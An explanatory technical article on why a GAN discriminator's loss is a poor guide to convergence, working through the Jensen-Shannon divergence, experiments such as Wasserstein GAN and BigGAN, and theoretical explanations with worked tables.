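# Why a GAN's discriminator loss does not show convergence, and what follows for training a policy against a learning grader

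## What does the loss of a GAN's discriminator measure?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new examples that resemble a collection of existing ones, most often images. It trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores samples as real or generated. Each update to the discriminator makes it better at telling the two apart, and each update to the generator makes its samples score as more real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

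A network trains by lowering a number called its loss, and engineers usually watch that number to see how training is going. Between 2014 and 2021, researchers found that a GAN discriminator's loss is a poor measure of how good the generator's samples are. This also matters for reinforcement learning, some of which now uses the same setup, in which a policy (a model that learns to obtain high scores) trains against a grader that is itself still learning.

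### The game and its two generator losses

Call the distribution of the real data p and the distribution of the generator's samples q. The generator G takes random noise z and returns a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues scored the pair with a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

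E is an average, over real samples in the first term and over noise in the second. The maximum of V is 0, which a discriminator reaches by giving every real sample a 1 and every generated sample a 0. Confident mistakes can lower V without limit. The discriminator is trained to maximize V, so its loss is −V, and a low loss means that it separates real from generated samples well.

The training program alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. It draws a batch of real samples and a batch of noise and, with the generator fixed, moves the discriminator's parameters one or more small steps in the direction that raises V. Then it draws fresh noise and, with the discriminator fixed, moves the generator's parameters one step. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per round. They didn't train the discriminator to its optimum each time because that would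 have taken too much computation and, on a finite dataset, led to overfitting. They relied on the discriminator staying close to its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly.

The generator's loss comes in two versions. In the minimax version, the generator minimises V, which amounts to minimising E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))] because the other term does not depend on the generator. This version is convenient for theory but trains badly. Early in training, the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence. Suppose it gives a sample a 0.01 probability of being real. The discriminator computes that probability by squashing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1, and the minimax loss changes at a rate of only 0.01 with respect to that score, so the generator gets almost no signal while its samples are still poor.

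The non-saturating version instead minimises −E[ln D(G(z))], which gives a rate of 0.99 in the same situation. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original GAN paper's code used this loss, as did most later implementations, while much of the theoretical criticism of "standard" GANs applies only to the minimax version. Both versions use the same discriminator loss. But with the non-saturating loss, the generator no longer minimises the quantity that the discriminator maximises, so one value function cannot describe both players.

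### The best discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Hold the generator fixed and ask what the best possible discriminator would output. At any particular x, the contribution to V is p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The discriminator's best output is 0.75 where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, and 0.5 where the two are equally common.

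Now put D* back into V. The result is the average of ln[p/(p + q)] over real samples plus the average of ln[q/(p + q)] over generated ones. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and each logarithm splits into −ln 2 and a remainder. The remainders are Kullback-Leibler divergences, where KL(p‖m) is the average of ln(p/m) over samples from p:

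V(D*, G) = −2 ln 2 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = 2 JSD(p, q) − 2 ln 2

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is half the sum of those two KL terms. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap. For image data, it may stay at ln 2 almost permanently, because a perfect discriminator always exists under conditions that Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) considered typical in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, D* outputs 1/2 everywhere and V equals −2 ln 2, or −1.386.

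When the discriminator is optimal, its loss measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between generated and real data, which equals V/2 + ln 2.

V/2 + ln 2 equals the JSD only when the discriminator is D*, the one that maximizes V. Any other discriminator gives a smaller V, so V/2 + ln 2 becomes a lower bound on the JSD. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) derives such bounds for a family of divergences and describes training as a double loop in which the inner loop tightens the bound and the outer loop improves the generator. In practice the inner loop is usually one step long. How loose the bound is then depends on the discriminator's size and on how recently it caught up with the generator. The bound can be tight in a toy problem. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several, using a small network as the discriminator, the final bound was about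 4% below the smallest JSD that any bell curve could have reached. They could check this because the exact answer was computable, which it is not for photographs.

Even the bound holds only for averages over the full distributions. If a discriminator has memorised its training images, the JSD estimate computed on those images can exceed the true JSD.

Papers and software also scale the loss differently, which can mislead anyone comparing curves. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) puts a factor of 1/2 in front of each term. The code in TensorFlow's *pix2pix*, a tutorial on image translation, logs the sum without that factor. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 on everything therefore has a loss of 0.693 under the first convention and 1.386 under the second. From here on, V means the full sum, which is −2 ln 2 at equilibrium, and a loss "per example" means −V/2, which is ln 2 at equilibrium.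 Values from papers that halve V are converted to this scale.

### A data set with two outcomes

Suppose the data contain only two kinds of thing, A and B, with A making up 80% of the real samples and B the other 20%, so that p = (0.8, 0.2). The generator produces them equally often, q = (0.5, 0.5). The best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 on A and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 on B. Then

V = 0.8 ln 0.615 + 0.2 ln 0.286 + 0.5 ln 0.385 + 0.5 ln 0.714 = −1.285

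and the JSD is (−1.285 + 1.386)/2 = 0.051. The generator is a little off, and the number is a little above zero.

The table varies the discriminator and the generator separately.

| Generator's q (A, B) | Discriminator's output on A, B | V | V/2 + ln 2 | True JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 (the best) | −1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615, 0.286 (the best) | −1.285 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
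| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.40 | −1.316 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 | 0.423 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.615, 0.286 (out of date) | −1.471 | −0.042 | 0 |

A discriminator that outputs 1/2 on everything gives V = ln ½ + ln ½ = −1.386 whatever q is. With this discriminator, the generator in the fifth row gets the same value as a perfect generator, even though it never produces A and so misses four fifths of the data. An untrained discriminator, or one too small to distinguish real data from generated data, would produce this value at every step.

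In the last row, the generator has just become perfect, but the discriminator is still suited to the previous generator. V drops below −1.386, and the estimate of the divergence becomes negative, which is impossible for a divergence. A discriminator loss above ln 2 per example is therefore a sign that the discriminator lags behind the generator or is miscalibrated.

### Why an ordinary loss is easier to read

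The loss of a network that learns to label photographs is its error on a fixed set of pictures with fixed labels. If the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the network has improved on that set, because the pictures and labels have stayed the same. Diffusion image generators and language models also train on "a well-defined, static objective", unlike GANs, according to *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes.

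The discriminator's loss measures its error against the current generator, which changes at the next update. When V falls, the generator may have improved, the discriminator may have got worse, or both may have changed by different amounts. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because V can stay the same when both networks improve at the same pace.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls GAN training a game rather than an optimisation problem because each player's loss depends on parameters that only the other player controls. Ordinary training usually lowers the loss steadily. In a game, a step that lowers one player's loss can raise the other's, and the two may keep undoing each other's progress. In the tutorial's smallest example, one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients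 in infinitely small steps, they circle that point forever at a constant distance.

### Three meanings of "converged"

Convergence in a GAN can mean that the parameters have stopped moving, that the two networks have reached an equilibrium, or that the generated distribution matches the real one. At an equilibrium, neither network could do better by changing alone, and the duality gap measures how far a pair of networks is from that state. A settled loss is usually enough for someone training a classifier, but a GAN can meet one of these three conditions without meeting the others.

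A GAN's parameters can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of GAN on synthetic clusters, handwritten digits and small photographs, and examined the points where training came to rest. These points were stable, but the generator's loss was at a saddle point, so it could have fallen further if the discriminator had stayed fixed. Instead, as the generator starts to move downhill, the discriminator changes and that direction becomes uphill. The researchers compared this to a ball held at the centre of a saddle by the saddle's rotation. The samples were still very good, and the researchers concluded that reaching an equilibrium may matter less than people had assumed.

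Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested for equilibrium more directly. They trained three standard GAN variants on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At an equilibrium, this extra training would not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six runs the loss fell quickly while the images got much worse, which suggests that either player's loss can be misleading on its own.

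Some GANs have no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved this for several cases, including normally distributed data with a wider spread than the generator can produce. The best discriminator then scores points far from the center as real, and if that discriminator is held fixed, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples outward, away from the data. If the generator can match the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives the same output everywhere.

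But an equilibrium does not always mean that the generator has learned the data. In the two-outcome example, if the discriminator can only output a constant, its best choice is 1/2 and no change to the generator affects V. Every generator is then at equilibrium, including the one that never produces A. Real discriminators are far more capable, but their size is still limited. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues, 2018, MIT lecture notes) describes a proof that a discriminator of limited size cannot reliably tell the true distribution from a large enough finite sample of it. A generator that had learned only such a sample could therefore produce output that the discriminator cannot reliably tell from real data.

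The 2014 paper proves that q converges to p. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round, and updates made directly to the distribution q. Real training instead adjusts a network's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this last gap and pointed to good results in practice.

A practitioner normally wants to know whether the generated distribution matches the real one, and cares less whether the parameters are still circling. Google's *GAN Training*, a page from its course for developers, warns that convergence in a GAN is often fleeting, because once the discriminator is reduced to guessing, the generator goes on training on meaningless feedback and its samples may get worse. The practitioner therefore has to choose which saved copy of the generator to keep. The discriminator's loss could settle that choice if the discriminator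 were at its optimum for each copy, but the loss curve alone doesn't show whether it was.

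## What did experiments find when they set the loss beside the samples?

One way to choose among saved copies of a generator would be to freeze each copy, train a new discriminator against it until the discriminator stops improving, and compare the losses. Arjovsky and Bottou did almost exactly this with a DCGAN, a GAN built from the convolutional layers common in image recognition. They froze its generator after 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training images) and trained a discriminator from scratch against each frozen copy.

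All three times, the discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero. Its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, and probably sooner than the plots show, because the plotted values were running averages. Arjovsky and Bottou called the samples after 25 epochs "remarkably good", yet a new discriminator still learned to separate them from real images without a mistake. The loss was near zero both for a generator that had barely begun training and for one that made good samples, so it didn't show which was better.

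The test covered one type of GAN, and the researchers judged the samples by eye. But the generators were held fixed, so the loss can't be explained by discriminators failing to keep up with changing generators.

Keeping the discriminator this strong throughout training would not have helped either. When the researchers used these well-trained discriminators to update the generators with the non-saturating loss, the samples got markedly worse.

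### Bedroom photographs

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) compared the discriminator's loss during ordinary training, which is the curve an engineer sees, with the generated samples. They trained standard GANs on 64×64-pixel photographs of bedrooms, using the non-saturating loss, and plotted V/2 + ln 2, the estimate of the JSD derived from the discriminator's loss.

The experiments used three pairs of networks. In the first, both networks were convolutional, as in a DCGAN. The samples improved during training, but their estimated distance from the data stayed level or rose. The second pair kept the convolutional discriminator but used a simpler generator made of fully connected layers. This generator produced worse images with a good deal of mode collapse, and the estimated distance rose again. In the third pair, both networks had fully connected layers, and the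 estimated distance rose and fell regardless of sample quality.

The estimate was often very close to its maximum, ln 2, which it approaches when the discriminator is confident and right. If the discriminator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on every image, real or generated, V is 2 ln 0.99 = −0.020 and the estimate is 0.683, against a maximum of 0.693. An estimate this high should mean that the generated images have almost no overlap with the real data. Arjovsky and colleagues saw such estimates both for generators that produced recognisable bedrooms and for generators that had collapsed to a single nonsensical image.

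Plotting the generator's loss instead of the discriminator's did not help, because for the convolutional pair it rose even as the samples got better.

The evidence is limited because the researchers judged quality by looking at the images, computed no correlation, and showed one smoothed curve for each pair. They were also promoting an alternative, the Wasserstein loss, whose curves in the same paper fell as the samples improved. Still, a single run in which the estimate rises while the samples improve is enough to show that the curve can move in the wrong direction, though three curves are too few to show how often this happens.

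Practitioners commonly take a discriminator loss of zero as a sign that training has failed. Anyone applying that rule of thumb to the bedroom experiment would have judged the convolutional GAN a failure while its samples were getting better.

### Failures made on purpose

It is hard to check what a generator has left out when the data are photographs. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, also used simpler data, including points in the plane that form a ring of bell-shaped clusters. A plot of the generator's output then shows which clusters are missing.

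The researchers kept the networks and the learning rate the same and changed only how often each network took a step. The GAN converged when both networks took equal numbers of steps. It settled into mode collapse with fifteen discriminator steps per generator step, and it diverged, never settling on a good solution, with fifteen generator steps per discriminator step.

In the converging run, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's loss rose, and then both levelled off. The curves from the other two runs were similar. The diverging run's losses varied a little more but were much lower on average than the converging run's, so choosing the run with the lowest losses would have meant choosing a failed one.

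This experiment was small and used toy data. The ratio of steps also differed between the runs, so part of the difference in loss may come from the ratio rather than from the quality of the generator. The loss is still an unreliable guide, because engineers tune this ratio and would be comparing runs like these.

### A discriminator reduced to guessing

The opposite pattern, a discriminator that outputs 1/2 on everything, should be a sign of success, since that is the best possible output against a perfect generator. A particle physics experiment was unusually well suited to checking this, because physicists can measure generated images independently of the discriminator.

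When particles collide at high energy, some of the products fly off in narrow sprays called jets. A jet image shows the energy that a jet deposits in a detector as a grid of pixels, here 25 by 25. Simulating jets in full detail is slow, so de Oliveira, Paganini and Nachman (2017), in *Learning Particle Physics by Example*, trained a GAN to imitate the output of an existing simulator. Some of the simulator's images, which served as the "real" data, showed jets from heavy particles called W bosons, and the rest showed ordinary jets from quarks and gluons.

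The researchers plotted the discriminator's outputs on real and generated images and found that they could not judge the generator's quality from those outputs. When the discriminator could not tell real images from generated ones, the generator might have succeeded, it might have collapsed, or neither network might have learned much yet. The researchers saw this last case in the first few epochs unless they had trained the discriminator beforehand. When the discriminator slowly got better at telling the images apart, the generator might still have been improving, but more slowly than the discriminator.

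So they chose when to stop training by computing the jet's mass and transverse momentum (the part of its momentum at right angles to the beam) from each image and checking how closely the distributions of the two quantities matched the simulator's. They picked the 34th of 40 epochs, though they noted that results were similar after only a handful of epochs. The masses of the generated W jets peaked near 80 GeV, the mass of the W boson, although nothing in the training had pushed the generator towards that value.

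At this epoch the discriminator's output was close to 1/2 for almost all generated images, as theory predicts. Even in this successful case, though, the generated and simulated distributions differed. The generator rarely made jets that could belong to either class. A classifier that de Oliveira and colleagues trained only on generated images also misclassified more of the simulator's jets than one trained on the simulator's images.

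Most fields have no equivalent of jet mass, but researchers still look for a measure outside the game between generator and discriminator. *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture* (2026) calls GAN loss functions "uninterpretable" and tracks training with two other measures. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. The other is based on dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching them to line up.

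*Unsupervised domain transfer* (2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring, compares the adversarial losses of one run with the model's accuracy on test recordings. The generator's and discriminators' losses moved in opposite directions. Accuracy did not fall immediately when the generator's loss began to fall, which the researchers welcomed because it made the exact stopping time less critical. This is only one run, but again the loss and the accuracy changed at different times.

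### BigGAN and the jump at collapse

In the largest of these experiments, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, 2019). Its discriminator used a hinge loss, which stops penalising a real image once its score is above 1 and a generated one once its score is below −1. A loss of zero therefore means that the discriminator scores every real image at least 2 points above every generated one. A discriminator that scores every image 0 has a loss of 2, so these losses are not comparable with V.

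The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, and then the model collapsed. In one typical run, the collapse came after about 200,000 steps. Sample quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, and the discriminator's loss jumped. Someone applying the rule of thumb that a loss near zero means failure would have mistaken the good part of training for the failure.

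The jump in the loss is more clearly tied to a single event than any other pattern in these experiments, and an engineer could reasonably set an alarm on it. But it came at the collapse, when the only thing left to do was go back to an earlier copy of the generator, and the engineer could not tell from the jump which copy was best.

Brock and colleagues also froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3, as the generator collapsed. The high loss reflected the generator's success only in the narrow sense that it could fool a discriminator that was no longer learning.

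Brock and colleagues suspected that the near-zero loss came from memorisation, so they tested uncollapsed discriminators on real photographs. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50% to 55% of the validation images, which were not used in training. This was true whatever method the researchers used to restrain overfitting. They concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set. They didn't regard this as a defect, since the discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful signal. But it is a serious problem for anyone reading the loss curve, because a discriminator with almost zero loss on the training images recognised new photographs as real only about half the time.

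The 50% figure is odd. A contributor to the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* pointed out that a discriminator that accepted only the images it had memorised would reject nearly every new photograph and score close to 0%. The contributor guessed that the network behaves more or less arbitrarily on images that resemble neither its training set nor the generator's output. That seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

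### Can the curve at least show that something is wrong?

BigGAN's jump suggests that a loss curve might warn of a problem even if it cannot measure quality. *Fluid Grey 2* (2025), a study of how well GANs learn architectural layouts, takes this view. It used pix2pix, a GAN that translates one image into another. In the last of four training runs, the researchers removed the boundary that had constrained the earlier ones. The loss curves then looked very different, and the output for the same sample kept changing from epoch to epoch instead of settling down as it had before. The researchers concluded that the curves alone could give a first idea of what had gone wrong, before anyone exported the results.

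The curves did give evidence of instability, but without earlier runs of the same model to compare with, the researchers would have found it hard to know which curves were abnormal. One of the pix2pix curves is also an ordinary error, measured pixel by pixel against a target image, so not all of the warning came from the adversarial losses. Nor did the instability show that the images had stopped improving, since they went from blurred to sharp even though the run never settled.

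The table shows the patterns from the five main experiments. "Near chance" means that the discriminator outputs about 1/2, and "near zero" means that it separates real from generated samples almost perfectly.

| Discriminator's loss | State of the generator | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Good: jet mass and momentum close to the simulator's | de Oliveira and colleagues |
| Near chance | Barely trained, or collapsed | de Oliveira and colleagues |
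| Near zero | Improving bedroom images | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| Near zero | Collapsed to one nonsensical image | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| Near zero, with a newly trained discriminator | Any stage tested, from 1 epoch to 25 | Arjovsky and Bottou |
| Near zero | High quality, before collapse | Brock and colleagues |
| Oscillating | No relation to sample quality | Arjovsky and colleagues |
| Falling, then level | Converged or mode-collapsed | Sidheekh and colleagues |
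| Similar, but lower on average and slightly more variable | Diverging | Sidheekh and colleagues |
| Sudden jump from near zero | Collapsing | Brock and colleagues |

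## Why does the loss fail to follow the samples?

The near-zero losses are the easiest of these patterns to explain. Arjovsky and Bottou give a geometric reason to expect them even when the images are good.

### Thin surfaces in a large space

A colour photograph of 64×64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, so it is one point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A generator makes its images from far fewer random numbers, often about 100. It can stretch and fold this input, but its images still lie on a surface, or a collection of surfaces, with at most as many dimensions as there are input numbers. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks built from the usual layers. Real photographs also seem to occupy a thin part of the space, since almost any random choice of pixel values looks like static. Arjovsky and Bottou didn't prove this second claim but relied on earlier evidence for it.

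Two thin surfaces in a large space rarely coincide. Two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points, but if they overlap along a stretch, almost any small shift of one curve ends the overlap. In any number of dimensions, after an arbitrarily small random shift, the two surfaces almost certainly either miss each other or meet in a set with fewer dimensions than either surface, and a random sample has zero probability of landing in that set.

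A perfect discriminator then exists. If the surfaces never touch and the smallest distance between them is δ, we can wrap each one in a layer of thickness δ/3. The discriminator outputs 1 throughout the layer around the real data and 0 throughout the layer around the generated data, and it changes smoothly in the gap between them. It classifies every sample correctly and is completely flat around each one. A second theorem extends the result to surfaces that cross, because the crossing contains practically no samples. The JSD is therefore ln 2 however close together the surfaces lie.

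The best discriminator's loss is therefore zero whether the generator makes static or near-perfect photographs. A discriminator still in training has a loss above zero, but that loss depends heavily on how far its training has progressed, which depends on its learning rate and number of steps. This would explain why the bedroom experiment produced nearly the same loss for recognisable rooms and for a single nonsensical image.

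The theorems allow the discriminator to be any smooth function. A real network might be unable to represent the perfect discriminator, or training might never reach it, but in the experiments with frozen generators the networks came very close.

A flat discriminator is also bad for training. The generator learns from how the discriminator's output would change if the image changed slightly, and on a flat region it wouldn't change at all. For the minimax loss, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the generator's gradient is smaller than

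M ε / (1 − ε)

where ε is the discriminator's distance from the perfect one, counting both its output and its slope, and M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. At ε = 0.5 the bound is M, and at ε = 0.01 it is about 0.01M. In their tests the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. So the minimax loss puts an engineer in a bind. The discriminator's loss measures the JSD only when the discriminator is close to optimal, and a generator facing such a discriminator has almost nothing to learn from.

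### Parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues gave an example small enough to solve by hand. The real data are points spread evenly along a vertical line segment at x = 0. The generator produces the same segment at x = θ, where θ is its only parameter, so it matches the real data exactly when θ = 0.

The JSD is ln 2 at θ = 1. It is still ln 2 at θ = 0.001, and it drops to 0 only at θ = 0 exactly. A generator that moves from 1 to 0.001 has covered 99.9% of the distance, yet the best discriminator's loss has been zero all the way. Nor does the JSD have any slope that could guide the generator towards the data. (The Wasserstein distance, which in this example is simply the size of θ, does.)

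Fedus and colleagues showed that a GAN can learn such data, although the argument above seems to rule this out. They placed the real data along a randomly chosen line in a high-dimensional space and used a generator that could also produce only a line. The discriminator had a single hidden layer and took five training steps for each of the generator's 200,000. With the non-saturating loss, the generator moved its line onto the data.

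It could do this because training does not follow the JSD. The JSD depends on the densities of the two distributions, which share no points here, while the training losses depend on the scores that an actual network gives to samples. The network's output generally slopes across the gap between the lines instead of forming two plateaus, and the non-saturating loss magnifies small differences between very low outputs.

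When the real and generated data form two bell curves far apart, the optimal discriminator's raw score is ln(p/q), which is a straight line with a constant slope if the curves have equal widths. After the score is squashed into the range from 0 to 1, it is nearly flat far from the real data. The non-saturating loss recovers the slope, so the generator gets a strong gradient even from an optimal discriminator.

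Fedus and colleagues concluded that the JSD is useful for describing where training ends but of little use for describing how it gets there. A GAN can reach equilibrium in many ways, and most of them do not lower the JSD at every step.

Their own results also show limits. As they added dimensions without changing the learning rate, the plain non-saturating GAN fitted the line less well than versions with a penalty on the discriminator's slope. It also did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. That fits what Arjovsky and Bottou saw when well-trained discriminators spoiled the samples. They had worked out what a non-saturating update does when the discriminator is optimal, which is to lower

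KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

The minus sign means that part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises samples that don't look real but hardly penalises leaving out part of the data, which may help explain why GANs often produce good images with little variety. They also proved that random errors in a nearly perfect discriminator can give these updates infinite variance. The proof assumes that errors in the discriminator's output are unrelated to errors in its slope, an assumption they admitted was too strong. However, the gradients they measured did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved.

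The parallel-lines experiment shows that a GAN's generator can improve without the discriminator loss reflecting it. The generator crossed the gap while the JSD stayed at ln 2, so a discriminator loss that measured the JSD exactly would have stayed at zero throughout the learning.

The generator's loss isn't a reliable measure of convergence either. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, points out that in most GANs this loss is not a divergence even when the discriminator is optimal. A divergence of zero corresponds to a discriminator output of 1/2, but the generator's loss keeps falling as the discriminator's output on generated samples rises past 1/2 towards 1. Each generator step therefore tends to push that output past 1/2 and leaves the discriminator out of date.

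Jolicoeur-Martineau observed that, in practice, the discriminator's objective is positive or large after the discriminator's turn and negative or very small after the generator's. The impossible estimate of −0.042 in the two-outcome example arose the same way. The height of a logged loss curve can therefore depend on whether the loss is recorded before or after the generator's turn. Replacing the generator's loss with a true divergence did not help on a synthetic spiral or on small photographs.

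### Discriminators that are too small

By contrast, a discriminator near chance may lack the capacity to detect what the generator leaves out. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) contains the proof about discriminators of limited size mentioned earlier in connection with equilibria.

Take all discriminators with p parameters and find the one with the largest gap between its average score on real samples and its average score on generated samples. Arora and colleagues called that gap the neural net distance. Now draw m samples from the real distribution and let the generator produce only those, over and over. If m is at least a constant times

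p ln(p/ε) / ε²

then, leaving out some factors that depend on how steep the networks are, the neural net distance is almost certainly at most ε. No discriminator of that size can do better.

The loss fails to follow the samples because a network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different scoring functions, roughly exponential in p. For any one function, the average over m samples is probably close to the true average, and the chance of an error larger than ε falls exponentially with mε². Once mε² is sufficiently larger than p, the averages are accurate to within ε for all the functions at once, so none of them can distinguish the generator's output from real data.

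The required m depends on the discriminator's size, not on the variety in the data. The number of modes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the generator could miss nearly all of them. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size limits it.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, before including the logarithm and the constant. CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity faces, has about 200,000. No one would say that a generator that could produce 100 million different faces had collapsed. The theorem therefore shows that a discriminator at chance doesn't prove the generator covers the data, but it doesn't explain a generator that makes one bedroom over and over, which even a modest discriminator ought to be able to detect. A trained discriminator may also fall well short of the best network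 of its size, and it would then miss larger gaps between the generator and the data.

Arora and colleagues also proved that a generator made of a mixture of enough small networks can reach an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator outputs 1/2 on every input, as it would against a perfect generator.

In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that a family of discriminators can tell any two different distributions apart if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function, and that even single-neuron networks meet this condition. This doesn't contradict the other theorem. A distance of exactly zero means that the distributions match, but a distance of 0.01 may mean very little, and training on finite data can at best show that the distance is small.

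### Discriminators that memorise

Removing the limits on the discriminator would make it useless in a different way. Two sets of samples drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions share no points, so the JSD between them is ln 2. An unlimited discriminator that sees only these samples would therefore separate a perfect generator's output from the real data without error, but it could not distinguish the training set from the output of a generator that had merely copied it. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which the family of discriminators must be large enough to identify the true distribution but small enough not to memorise the samples.

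Memorising the training photographs lowers the discriminator's loss even if the generator never changes. Suppose the generator is perfect, so no discriminator can beat guessing on new photographs. The table gives the loss per example for three discriminators, first with the training photographs as the real data and then with new photographs.

| Discriminator's output | Loss with training photographs | Loss with new photographs |
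|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on everything | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 on training photographs, 0.5 on everything else | 0.352 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 on training photographs, 0.01 on everything else | 0.010 | 2.308 |

The generator is perfect in every row, but an engineer watching the usual curve would see the loss fall from 0.693 to 0.010 and might conclude that the generator was failing. BigGAN's discriminator had near-perfect accuracy on training images but near-chance accuracy on validation images, which suggests that something like this happens in large models too. Computing the loss on photographs kept out of training would show the memorising, but it wouldn't show whether a discriminator that hadn't memorised anything was too small.

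### Two networks going round in circles

The loss can mislead even when the discriminator has exactly the right capacity. To show why, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin reduced a GAN to two numbers, θ and ψ, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). All the real data are at the point 0. The generator always outputs the point θ, and the discriminator gives any point x the raw score ψx, where a high score marks x as generated. They called this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. For this problem, a linear discriminator is as powerful as any other function. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

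If the generator starts at θ = 1, the generated point lies to the right of the real one, so the discriminator increases its slope ψ, and a positive slope pushes the generator to the left. The slope keeps increasing while the generator is on the right, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

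At θ = 0 the generator matches the data perfectly, but the loss does not flatten the discriminator, because the point 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the slope. The discriminator keeps any slope it has and pushes the generator off the data again.

Near an equilibrium, a matrix approximately describes how the two networks move together. The pair approaches the equilibrium if the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are negative, moves away if any are positive, and rotates if the eigenvalues have imaginary parts. Mescheder and colleagues found that the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are purely imaginary, ±i/2 with the standard loss, so the pair rotates without getting closer. This can't happen when a single network lowers a single loss, because the matrix is then symmetric and all its eigenvalues are real.

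Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, compare this rotation to a merry-go-round, where a rider who wants to reach the centre has to walk at right angles to the direction of travel. They propose an update that moves in roughly this way, but warn that in some games it makes a stable equilibrium unstable. They also note that people often train a GAN until V stabilises, which may never happen in a game that keeps rotating.

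Close to its equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN is, apart from constants, the game with payoff θψ that served earlier as the smallest example of circling. Real training takes finite steps, so let both players move at once with a step of 0.1. The generator lowers the payoff and the discriminator raises it:

θ → θ − 0.1ψ, ψ → ψ + 0.1θ

If we square both new values and add them, the cross terms −0.2θψ and +0.2θψ cancel, leaving 1.01(θ² + ψ²). The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, and after 100 steps the distance is 1.64 times its initial value. Starting from (1, 0), the game runs as follows.

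| Step | Generator θ | Discriminator ψ | Payoff θψ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 24 | −0.82 | 0.77 | −0.63 | 1.13 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.20 | 1.64 |

The payoff oscillates around zero. It is close to zero at step 16, when the generator is almost perfect, and again at step 32, when the generator is further from the data than it was at the start. Smoothing the curve, as engineers often do, would make it more misleading, because the positive and negative values would largely cancel and leave a nearly flat line while both players spiralled outwards.

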